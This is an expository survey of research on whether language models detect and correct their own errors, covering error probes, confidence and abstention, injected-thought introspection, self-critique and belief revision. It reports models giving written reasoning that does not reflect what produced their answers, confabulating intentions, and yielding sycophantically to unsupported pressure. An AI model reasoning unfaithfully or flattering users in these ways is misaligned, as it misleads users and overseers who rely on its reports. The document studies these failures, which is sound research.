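A model has to detect a fault in how it reaches answers before it can correct it. Unless a user points out the mistake, the model has only its own states and text as evidence. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) distinguishes three ways a system can relate to information. A system contains information if someone examining its internal states could recover it. It uses information that affects which conclusions it reaches, or which ones it keeps when challenged. Information is available to the system's self-assessment if it affects the system's judgments about whether its conclusions are justified. A person catching a ball uses information about its speed that she could not put into words. A model may likewise contain or use information about its errors that does not affect its self-assessment.

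### How a probe detects errors

Researchers recover what a model contains by training probes. To make a probe that detects errors, they ask a model many questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and record the activations the model computed as it answered. Each recording is a long list of numbers, h. A simple probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

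P(right) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w is the probe's list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the marks as well as possible, while the language model itself stays the same. The researchers then test the probe on answers that were not used to train it.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on four small language models. The probes worked best on activations from the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On one set of trivia questions, a probe on Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.85 at separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. (The question came from a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, an early demonstration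 that language models can judge their own answers with some reliability.)

Both scores are areas under the ROC curve, or AUCs. If someone picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random, the AUC is the probability that the detector ranks them correctly, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(score of the right answer > score of the wrong answer)

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The probe correctly orders about 85 of every 100 such pairs, and the model's own judgment correctly orders about 74. The share of errors each method catches depends on how low a score must be before someone treats the answer as wrong, so these figures don't measure it.

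The gap suggests that Mistral contained information about its errors that its self-assessment did not use. But the comparison favors the probe, which was trained on many marked answers, while the model judged its own answers without such training. The probes also transferred poorly to tasks that required different skills from the ones they were trained on, doing no better than a method that used only the probabilities the model gave its own words. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode several distinct kinds of truthfulness. If so, there may be no single error signal that a self-assessment could use.

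A model may also fail to use information it contains. In some cases, a probe could identify the correct answer to a question that the model frequently got wrong. Even a perfect signal of correctness would not show whether the model had reasoned well, because two mistakes can cancel out and produce the right answer. According to Agolli, no study has yet measured a signal that tracks whether a model's reasoning was sound.

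### Confidence and declining to answer

One sign that a model uses information about its errors is that it declines to answer when it is likely to be wrong. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 four-option trivia questions, and it got 63.7% right. They measured its confidence by the probability it gave to its chosen answer, rescaled to match how often it was right. When they added a fifth option, not to answer, GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. Its confidence in the four-option round predicted when it would decline much better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or decline.

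Declining questions made GPT-4o only a little more accurate, with 69.1% of its remaining answers correct. Its confidence had an AUC of 0.90, so declining the questions on which it was least confident should have raised its accuracy considerably more. GPT-4o used some of the information in its confidence when choosing which questions to decline, but left much of it unused.

To test whether low confidence causes a model to decline questions, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose activations they could change. They computed Gemma's average activations on questions where it was confident, then subtracted its average on questions where it was not. While Gemma responded to other questions, they added this difference to its activations to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower its confidence. At the strongest settings, Gemma declined 66.5% of questions when they lowered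 its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it.

This is weaker evidence than the size of the swing suggests. The researchers sorted the questions by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in declining. The difference they added therefore included Gemma's inclination to decline, and changing that inclination would affect how often it declined even if confidence had no influence of its own. The GPT-4o result does not have this problem, because GPT-4o's confidence was measured in a round where it could not decline.

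Kumaran and colleagues also showed each of four models its own earlier answer and asked how likely that answer was to be right. These stated judgments separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' answer probabilities did. They still helped predict when a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers accounted for those probabilities. A model's self-assessment and its decision to decline therefore seem to share some information that its answer probabilities don't capture.

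Stated confidence had much less influence in Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* The researchers told ten models that a right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would cost λ points, and declining would earn nothing. A model with confidence c that answers can expect to score

c − λ(1 − c)

which is above zero only if c is greater than λ / (1 + λ). With a penalty of 1, it should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 10 it needs about 91%, and with a penalty of 100 it needs 99%.

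The models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, almost never declined to answer questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, however high the penalty for a wrong answer. At penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but only 25.6% of its choices to answer or decline were consistent with its stated confidence. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

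The two studies are compatible, because a model can decline more often when it is less confident without declining more often when the penalty for mistakes rises. Kumaran and colleagues also gave their models more help, either by urging caution or by stating how confident a model had to be before answering. The models in the other study had to work out the required confidence from the penalty. Even with this help, results depended on how the instructions were worded. Gemma rarely declined until the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose the most effective one. Wang and colleagues add that a model's internal confidence may fit its decisions better than the confidence it states.

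Confidence also affects whether a model keeps an answer. In the earlier experiments on advice about a city's latitude, Gemma readily changed its answer when its confidence was below a certain threshold, and abruptly became resistant above it. Someone who controlled how she forms beliefs could adjust that threshold to suit the situation. These models mostly seem to need an instruction to adjust it, and they sometimes ignore the instruction.

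### Predicting one's own behavior

Introspection would connect a model's self-assessment more directly to its internal states. To test for this, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behavior in hypothetical scenarios. Each model predicted its own behavior better than other models trained on that same behavior did, though only on simple tasks. *Looking Inward* argues that a model therefore has access to facts about itself that outsiders lack.

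A model might predict its own behavior better than another model does without introspecting. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that the advantage may come from differences in the two models' training data or in how they learn. Models are also generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and a model resembles itself most. Or a model might run through the scenario and report the result, as a person can predict her answer to "What is 7 × 8?" by working it out, without examining her own mind. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) uses a benchmark designed to exclude some of these explanations and finds that frontier models have privileged access to their own tendencies, although success on one task does not reliably carry over to others.

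### Injected thoughts

Predictions about behavior are an indirect test, because nobody checks them against the model's internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, instead put something into a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed. The experiment had three steps:

1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. What remained was a representation of that word's concept.
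2. He told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into its activations, and asked whether it detected one.
3. In some trials he added the representation to the activations while the model read the question and answered.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported detecting a thought before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept correctly. A model that mentioned the concept first might have inferred the injection from its own text, as an observer could. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, Anthropic's released models never claimed to detect a thought. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions, so its reports were not just the result of a general tendency to agree.

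In another experiment, Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in its reply. He then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey added a representation of bread to the activations from before the reply, Opus 4.1 became more likely to accept the word as its own and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The model therefore used its earlier activations to judge whether it had intended the word, which is a form of self-monitoring. Its explanation was still false, much like those of people in choice-blindness experiments who explain why they chose a jam they had not chosen.

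Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states. He told them to copy out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums. The representation of aquariums was stronger than when he told them not to think about aquariums, though it was above its usual level in both cases. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. All the models showed this effect, including those poor at detecting injected thoughts, and Lindsey notes that it may not require any introspection. The result shows that a model can hold a concept in its activations on request, which is much less than controlling what it believes.

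### What the reports track

Later experiments mostly confirm that models can detect injections, but cast doubt on what they are detecting. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. The models often detected that something was unusual but could not identify it, and named a concept that nobody had injected.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a third kind of trial to the usual two. In these trials, the prompt alone pushed the model toward a concept, without any change to its activations. Four open models still frequently reported an injection, even when told to distinguish the two cases. Their reports seem to track whether something is odd, not whether someone has tampered with their internal states. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on the Claude models because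 only Anthropic can alter their activations. They also found that probes given only the names in a question, such as "France" and "Rome", predicted the Belief Dominance labels at least as well as the models had, which weakens that study's evidence of self-monitoring.

Singh and colleagues count a system as introspective only if it represents its own states as its own, rather than merely responding to them. By that standard, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some number gets too large does not introspect, however accurate it is. Lindsey agrees that his experiments do not directly demonstrate such representations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models detect anomalies through a fairly complex mechanism spread over many directions in the activations. The ability appeared in posttraining, not pretraining. Models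 also have more of this ability than they ordinarily show, since removing the activations associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50%.

A general sense that something is odd could be enough for self-correction. A person who feels that a calculation has gone wrong can check it without knowing where the feeling came from. It is harder to know whether ordinary mistakes trigger the same mechanism, because a wrong answer, unlike an injected concept, may fit well with everything else the model is processing.

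### Information that a model uses but does not report

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that a model can use information that isn't available for it to report. The paper examines which of a model's activations the model can put into words, rather than its errors. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that people can report and reason with information only after the brain has broadcast it widely through a "global workspace".

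Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates a direction in the activations for each word in a model's vocabulary. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later, on average over a thousand texts. Only about 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations. Yet the model's verbal reports depend on them almost entirely. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They then replaced part of its representation of that sport with the corresponding part for another sport. When they replaced the small part that the lens picks out, the new sport was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the rest, about 93% of the representation, this happened in 5% of trials.

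In another experiment, Sonnet continued a text with lines of a fixed width. It broke its lines in the right places, so it must have been using the width, but no numbers showed up in the lens. When the researchers asked how wide the lines were, numbers appeared in the lens and the model correctly answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for ones in the sixties changed this answer to 65. The same swap did not change where the model broke its lines when it was only continuing the text.

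The experiment also suggests that availability can change, since a direct question made the line width available for the model to report. If information about errors behaves the same way, the right question could make more of it available to a model's self-assessment, and the gap Orgad and colleagues found might partly reflect how they asked. Even then, a model would not be able to report everything it contains. The lens is also an imperfect guide because it finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

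### Whether written reasoning produces the answer

A model can also examine its own written reasoning, but this reveals little about an answer that the reasoning did not produce. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites studies up to 2025, including one by Arcuschin and colleagues, in which models gave plausible reasons that left out what had determined their answers. Its own experiments compare the written reasoning with the answer the model would have given at each point in it.

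The study tracked the progress of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, in three ways. A probe predicted the final answer from the model's activations so far. A second method cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. In the third, another language model read the reasoning and judged whether it had reached an answer yet.

On MMLU-Redux, a test mostly of factual recall, the probe and the early answers matched the final answer well from the start, long before the reader could predict it. The models wrote as if they were still working out an answer they could already have given. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which the probe and the reader improved during the reasoning differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on the harder GPQA-Diamond.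 For gpt-oss-120b, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning may have been for show even on hard questions.

On an easy question, a probe might succeed because the model will predictably reach the right answer, so its success does not prove that the model has already settled on an answer. Better evidence comes from stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence was high. This cut token use by up to 80% on the easier test, with similar accuracy, and by 30% on the harder test.

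Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a different kind of decision, whether to call an external tool. A probe reading the model's activations could often predict the decision before the model had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision changed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the reasoning that followed often justified the new one. A model that reread this reasoning to check its decision would find support for a choice the researchers had caused.

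There is also good evidence that written reasoning can affect what a model does. In the maze experiments, a model mostly followed reasoning that researchers had transplanted from another decision. Gurnee and colleagues found that when they suppressed the activations their lens picks out, a model's performance on math problems fell much less if it wrote out its steps. Apparently the written steps can hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in its activations.

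Nagel's question of how often reflection is idle is easier to answer for language models, because researchers can measure how much difference written reasoning makes. It makes little difference on easy recall, as Kornblith would expect, but a large difference on hard science questions. His example of the doctor involves a difficult diagnosis, so if people are like models in this respect, reflection is less likely to be idle in that case.

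The comparison has limits, because much of Kornblith's evidence is about explaining past choices, not checking answers. Models are also unreliable at explaining themselves, as when Opus 4.1 explained why it had thought of bread. But the doubts they express while working on a question often seem genuine. Boppana and colleagues looked for places where a model backtracked or wrote that it had realized something. These were almost always in responses where the probe also showed a large change in the answer the model was heading toward, so such doubts are usually more than a habit of style. They could not consistently show that the written doubt and the internal change happened at the same moment, so it is unclear whether writing down the doubt caused the change.

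## Prompting and self-written context as control over belief

When a model writes down a doubt, that doubt becomes part of its context, as does anything a user or developer writes. This text affects the model's activations but not its weights, so its influence ends with the context unless someone saves the text and reloads it.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, traced what happens inside a model when added text proposes an answer. They gave open models arithmetic problems together with a suggested result. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model's most common wrong answer was the leading candidate on 48.3% of problems before the prompt suggested it and on 97.7% after. The suggestion worked mainly by strengthening that answer, and its effect on the correct answer was about a ninth as large.

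Swapping activations between runs showed that the suggestion's influence is first at the position of the suggested number. About four-fifths of the way through the layers, it moves to the position where the model produces its answer. Acceptance fell from 85.7% to 33.1% when the prompt attributed the same number to an unrelated problem, so the model was not simply copying a nearby number.

### Claims and methods

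A prompt can assert something, or it can tell the model how to reach an answer. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) illustrates the difference with a task in which a model must choose one of three candidates. A candidate with priority wins, and if nobody has priority, the highest score wins. A scored 7, B scored 9, C scored 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws B's priority and asks again. The right answer is still B, because B also has the highest score.

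Suppose the user adds, "The answer is B." A model that goes along with this gets the question right. But if B had scored 6, the correct answer would have been A, and the same prompt would still have led the model to answer B. The prompt also doesn't help the model with the next set of candidates.

If the user instead adds, "Consider the evidence that remains before you answer," a model that follows this instruction chooses whichever candidate has the highest score, A or B, and can do the same with the next set. "Weigh your sources before answering" works similarly for questions of fact.

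Only the second kind of prompt resembles a change in doxastic disposition. Sophie's resolution to be less hasty did not include the meaning of "ad hoc", just as this instruction does not include the answer to who wins. Such a prompt can also resemble a bad disposition, as the Belief Dominance study's instruction to treat the user as authoritative resembles gullibility, even though it applies to any number of questions.

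Describing a method in a prompt does not ensure that a model follows it. Park and colleagues tested ten open models on the candidate task, and all of them chose correctly at first. After the user withdrew the priority, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the time when it should stay the same. Llama-3.1-8B kept the right answer in 91.1% of the latter cases and Qwen3-14B in 17.1%. Many models seem to have abandoned an answer when it lost only one of the reasons for it. The withdrawn sentence also stays in the context, so a model has to disregard text that it is still processing.

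The researchers then told five of the models to consider the remaining evidence. When the answer should stay the same, this instruction raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on the candidate task and by 3.2 points on average across four tasks. Just asking the models to be accurate produced gains of 7.0 and 1.4 points, so describing the right method added less than two points in both cases.

Having the models write a brief reason before answering worked much better, raising accuracy across all ten models from 46.7% to 74.5% on the candidate task. This method also relied on a prompt, but following the prompt added text to the context that the answer could draw on. A model that has to reply with a single letter can't write out its reasoning first. Written reasons did not always help, though. Some models seem to have taken the loss of priority to mean that the candidate was ruled out entirely.

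### Weighing new evidence

Someone who responds well to reasons gives new evidence the right weight against what she already thinks. Kawada and Kellis measured how models do this. Let q(y) be the probability a model gives to answer y before it sees a suggestion. After it sees evidence e, which proposes a particular answer, its new probabilities are roughly

p(y | e) ∝ q(y)ʷ × exp(φₑ(y))

Here φₑ is how strongly the evidence pulls toward the answer it supports, and w is the weight the model gives its earlier view. Under Bayes' rule, w is 1. On arithmetic problems, the nine models tested had weights between 0.20 and 0.65, so all of them gave their earlier views less weight than Bayes' rule does.

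For example, suppose a model assigns 127 nine times the probability of 137, and these are the only possible answers. A source that is right three times out of four then says 137. By Bayes' rule, the odds for 127 should fall from 9:1 to 3:1. If w is 0.4, the original odds first shrink to 9⁰·⁴, or about 2.4:1, and the same source then makes 137 slightly more likely than 127.

Models were also easier to persuade of mistakes they were already inclined to make. Gemma-4-31B accepted its own most common wrong answer 65.4% of the time, but comparable wrong answers only 6.4% of the time. A second opinion from a similar model could therefore be especially harmful, because the two may make the same mistakes.

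The most worrying result comes from a task in which models had to assign "true" or "false" to a set of variables to satisfy a list of logical conditions. Such an assignment is hard to find but easy to check. When the prompt supplied an assignment that broke a condition, twelve models adopted it 93% to 100% of the time. They did so at similar rates even for assignments they had rejected when asked only to check them, and Qwen3-32B adopted every faulty assignment despite having rejected them all.

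These models rejected and adopted assignments in separate trials, so when a model adopted an assignment, its context did not contain the rejection, and it may never have checked the assignment. The model may also have accepted the assignment without believing it. Ministral-3B could solve only 2.6% of these problems unaided, so it usually had no better answer to give.

Further tests on science problems let the models write out their work before answering. Ten of the twelve wrote very little. Gemma-4-31B wrote more, and it adopted 45% of wrong suggestions in the one-third of cases where it wrote least and 21% in the one-third where it wrote most. The researchers did not control how much it wrote, so this does not prove that the extra work caused the difference, but it is consistent with the effect of brief written reasons on Park's models.

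Models often correct themselves when they receive good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models reference notes that supported the right answers to questions the models had got wrong. The models corrected 54% to 64% of their errors on average, depending on the model. When the same notes began with "I think", as if they were the user's opinion, the models corrected 40% to 56%. Some caution about a user's opinion is reasonable, but many of these notes contained facts or derivations that a model could assess on their merits.

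### Pressure without evidence

A user can also push back without offering any evidence. In an early large test, *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, answer classification questions and then challenged every answer with a line such as "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

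The models lost accuracy even though each was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, which seems like a sign of good judgment. This happened because they had more right answers than wrong ones to change. GPT-4 began with about 88% of its answers right, then changed 10.4% of the right ones and 30.3% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it abandoned about nine right ones and corrected at most four wrong ones.

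Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, compared models' reactions to advice with what Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a model has confidence p in one of two answers, and an adviser who is right with probability r recommends the other. The model's new confidence should be

p′ = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r]

Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two possible answers, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to about 63%, and it should keep its answer. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule warranted. In the example, an overreaction of that size would lower confidence to about 37%, and the model would switch answers. Supporting advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.095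 times as far as warranted, so it overreacted mainly to contrary advice.

Some of the advice came from an adviser who was right half the time on questions with two options, so it provided no information. When this adviser disagreed with Gemma's hidden first answer, Gemma still usually switched unless its initial confidence had been above about 77%.

Newer models differ in which kinds of pressure change their answers, so a model that resists one kind may still yield to another. Huang and Zhang also tested eleven models on 240 short moral scenarios and measured how much more often each model changed its verdict with a user's remark than without one. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points more often when the user tentatively questioned its verdict. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern,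 with an increase of 13.1 points for the opposite opinion and 21.7 for the questioning. The remarks had no measurable effect on Claude Opus 5.

Most of the large changes occurred when a model's own verdicts were already divided. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on the ten scenarios where it was most divided, compared with 25.5 points overall. A user's unsupported opinion is a poor reason for a model to go from undecided to nearly always agreeing, though it is reasonable for an undecided model to be somewhat easier to move. These scenarios have no answer key, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake.

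Repeating an opinion adds no new evidence, but it can sway a model as if it did. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that three small open models changed their answers more often when the user gave an opinion over several rounds than when the user gave it once.

Making models more stubborn is not a good solution, because it can also make them too skeptical of real evidence. Ma and colleagues found that the four models they tested abandoned between 17.1% and 73.6% of their right answers when a user proposed a wrong one and asked whether they were sure. They then trained the models to hold on to right answers under pressure. On a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B gave in fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the rate at which it corrected its errors in response to real evidence also fell, by about 50 points.

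### Who writes the context

Markers in the context indicate who wrote each part. Developers usually put their instructions in a system prompt, which comes before the conversation and applies to everyone who uses the product. They also train models to follow the system prompt when a user's instructions conflict with it. A method set in the system prompt reaches many more conversations than one set by a user, but the developer chooses it.

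How much a model trusts a piece of text depends on where the text appears to come from. In Kawada and Kellis's experiments, all nine models gave less weight to their own earlier view when a suggestion arrived as the output of a tool than when it came from a user. Users could gain some of the same authority by attributing the suggestion to a tool. Models accepted a wrong number more often after "my calculator showed" than after "I believe the answer is", with a median difference of 17.6 points. Unless something outside the text verifies the source, anyone who can write in the context can make their text appear to come from a more reliable source than it does.

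The model's own text affects it differently. Seeing its first answer made Gemma overconfident by about 21 points when it received no advice. But it could still reject a wrong answer shown as its own. When Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its correct answer with the wrong one, it rejected the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they displayed its real answer.

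Text in the context can also make a model less likely to abandon an answer, even if the text gives no good reason for it. Huang and Zhang inserted text where a model's first reply would go. Adding a rationale to a moral verdict made models slightly less likely to abandon it under pressure. Filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument had much of the same effect. On the counter task, an inserted derivation could protect a wrong answer as well as a right one.

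Many AI agents now keep notes or memory files that they write in one session and read in a later one. Suppose an agent gets the candidate question wrong and writes in its file, "When someone withdraws a reason, check whether another reason supports the same answer." If the file loads at the start of every session, the note could affect how the agent answers questions for months. This is the closest that prompting comes to Sophie's resolution. If the agent wrote only "B won", it would save a claim rather than a method, and if it misunderstood its mistake, it would save a bad method.

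Notes can also change a model in ways nobody intended. Geng and colleagues had models research political and historical figures, taking notes as they went. Afterward, the models' stated beliefs had changed on 1.7% to 10.8% of political questions. The researchers also gave them tasks in which each choice implied a position, much as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. Those choices changed in 8.1% to 24.7% of cases. Some of this may be random variation, but if choices really do change more often than stated beliefs, asking an agent for its views would miss much of the change in its behavior.

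Deliberate persuasion had larger effects. When another model argued with GPT-5 by presenting facts, GPT-5's stated beliefs changed in 72.7% of cases and its choices in 43.3%. Stated beliefs mostly changed in the first few rounds, while choices kept changing as the conversation continued.

These changes were not always responses to evidence about the question. After reading long political texts, models tended to move toward the politics of the text. Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most closely related to each survey question, but this did not consistently reduce the shift. The models seem to have picked up a general outlook from the text.

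### Doubt and revision outside the model

A developer can build the rules for belief revision into the software around a model instead of asking the model to revise its beliefs sensibly. *Truth for Believable AI* (Cochinescu, 2026) does this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model. The software stores the system's beliefs between sessions, with a confidence score and a source for each. The score and source determine whether the system asserts a claim, hedges it or declines to answer. For example, if the system only inferred a claim, it never asserts it without a hedge.

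When a user corrects a stored belief, the system accepts the correction if its confidence in that belief is below 0.75 or if a separate collection of documents supports the user. Otherwise it keeps the belief and records that it refused. For example, if it believes with a confidence of 0.9 that a certain city is a country's capital, it will accept a user's correction only if the documents support it, and will then admit that it was wrong.

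In tests on geography questions, the system accepted 12 of 27 true corrections (44%) to beliefs it held and 19 of 131 false ones (15%). This difference was mostly due to the documents, which covered 34 of the 60 countries and were out of date on only one. When the system had no stored belief about a fact, it accepted every correction, true or false.

The system reports an error only if its log contains a matching revision. Claude Haiku, by contrast, wrote that it was recalculating the counter but showed no calculation. The system's expressions of doubt were less successful and did not track accuracy closely enough to meet the standard Cochinescu had set. One cause was a misleading measure of confidence, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Used alone, this measure scored 0.41 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, where guessing would score 0.5. Measuring confidence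 by whether the model repeatedly gave the same answer raised the score to 0.66. With only 60 facts, neither score is clearly different from chance.

The system has something like a standing belief-forming disposition, but Cochinescu wrote the rules that make it up, and the system cannot revise them. It resembles Grimm's supermarket, where a monitoring system made the doors more reliable without making them autonomous. Treating the model and the software as a single believer would not change this, because the larger system did not choose its standards either.

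### Aim, reach and accuracy

When a user or developer writes the prompt, the aim of believing more accurately is initially theirs. A model could make the aim its own, as Sophie did after Carrie corrected her, but following an instruction is not enough to show that it has. It would be better evidence if the model noticed a mistake and, unprompted, saved a rule for avoiding similar ones. Geng's models chose some of what they read and noted, but the researchers chose the topics and a workflow that called for research.

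A claim in a prompt may affect only one answer, while a method can affect every answer in the same context. Saving either in a memory file extends its effect to later sessions. Campbell keeps his palate if he loses his tasting notes, but a model goes back to answering as it did before if someone deletes its memory file. In Olson's terms, a saved method changes the believer's disposition only if the believer includes both the model and the file.

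Accuracy depends on what information or reasoning the added text contains. Reference notes corrected more than half of the errors in Ma's tests, and brief written reasons considerably helped the models Park tested. Telling those same models to consider the remaining evidence helped only a little, and challenges without evidence made the models Laban tested less accurate. An agent may therefore gain little from saving a good rule unless it also does what the rule requires.

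## Self-critique and when it improves an answer

Self-critique is one way to make a model do the checking that a saved rule calls for. The model examines its own answer and may then revise it, usually in four steps:

1. **Answer.** The model answers a question.
2. **Critique.** A prompt asks the model to review its answer and report any problems.
3. **Revise.** The model answers again, with its first answer and the critique in the context.
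4. **Stop.** The model or the software around it keeps the new answer or starts another round.

Some versions of self-correction skip the written critique and just ask the model for a better answer. In intrinsic self-correction, the model uses only what it learned in training and what is already in the context. In other versions, it also receives new information, such as an error message from running a program, a search result, a proof checker's result or another model's feedback.

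Critique can help even without new information, because checking an answer may be easier than finding it. Someone who has trouble solving an equation can easily check a proposed solution by substituting it into the equation. But rereading an answer will not give a model a fact it never learned.

### Gains and losses from a second attempt

A self-assessment can be mistaken, as Agolli stresses, so self-critique may spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that the model fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

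new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

The first term counts the right answers that survive and the second counts the errors that the model fixes. Subtracting a gives the change in accuracy, (1 − a)f − ab, which is positive only if

f > ab / (1 − a)

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, then revises them. It spoils 10% of the right answers, which is 8, and fixes 20% of the wrong ones, which is 4. Its accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.76, although it is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. To improve its accuracy, it would have to fix more than 40% of its errors. If it had started with 95 right answers, spoiling 10% of them would lower its accuracy even if it fixed every error.

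Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, used this formula to study 29 open models. On grade-school math problems, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 35% of its errors but changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. On a reading test, the larger Llama-3.1-70B also fixed 35% of its errors and changed only 5% of its right answers to wrong ones. Yet the smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points because it started with only 17% of answers right, while the larger model's fell by 1.1 points because it started with 89% right. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test.

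The smaller model's gain may overstate how much its answers improved. Benchmarks often mark a correct answer as wrong when the grading software can't extract it from the response, and a second attempt may simply state the same answer more clearly. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated these clearer restatements from real changes of answer, mostly in small and mid-sized models, and most of the large apparent gains disappeared. A first score of 17% is suspiciously low for Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 40% of much harder competition problems in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026).

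A model could avoid some losses by revising only when revision is likely to help. Zhang trained small classifiers to predict when it would, using signals from the first response such as the model's confidence. On the reading test, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer, but reached 86.0% when a classifier chose which answers to revise. But on a test of causal reasoning, Qwen3-Coder-30B would have risen from 56.1% to 83.7% by revising every answer, while using its classifier left accuracy at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory. Predicting when revision will help is also harder than predicting errors, since a doubtful answer may still be wrong after revision.

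### What early experiments found

By 2023, several studies had reported that language models could greatly improve their answers by criticizing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that some of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so a model that had answered correctly could not change its answer. This sets b to zero, so accuracy cannot fall, and even a model that picked a new answer at random would improve.

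Huang and colleagues ran the loop for up to two rounds with and without this help. GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the help, but without it the score fell to 38.1% after one round and was 41.8% after two. GPT-4, also without the help, fell from 95.5% to 89.0% on grade-school math. They suggest that the common-sense score dropped so far because the test's wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems pushes it toward one of them.

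The prompt's wording also affected the score. GPT-4-Turbo initially scored 84.0% on the common-sense test. After one round, it scored 81.5% with a prompt stating that the answer could be correct or incorrect, and 74.5% with a prompt to decide whether the answer was correct and, if not, find the problems.

Some earlier gains from self-critique came from a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write text using a set of required words, and the critique prompt included instructions that the first prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues put better instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first answer, and self-critique lowered the score to 75.1%.

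They also tested debate, in which copies of a model criticize one another's answers. Three copies of GPT-3.5, producing nine responses in total, answered 83.0% of the math problems correctly. Taking the most common answer among nine independent responses gave 88.2%. Self-critique uses extra computation, so an improvement over the first answer doesn't show that criticism is the best use of that computation.

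In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024. They counted a test as fair only if the model's first answer was the best it could give with the information later available for the critique. By that standard, they found no major study in which prompting alone had produced successful self-correction on general tasks. Models could usually improve an answer when given reliable feedback, but could not reliably produce such feedback themselves.

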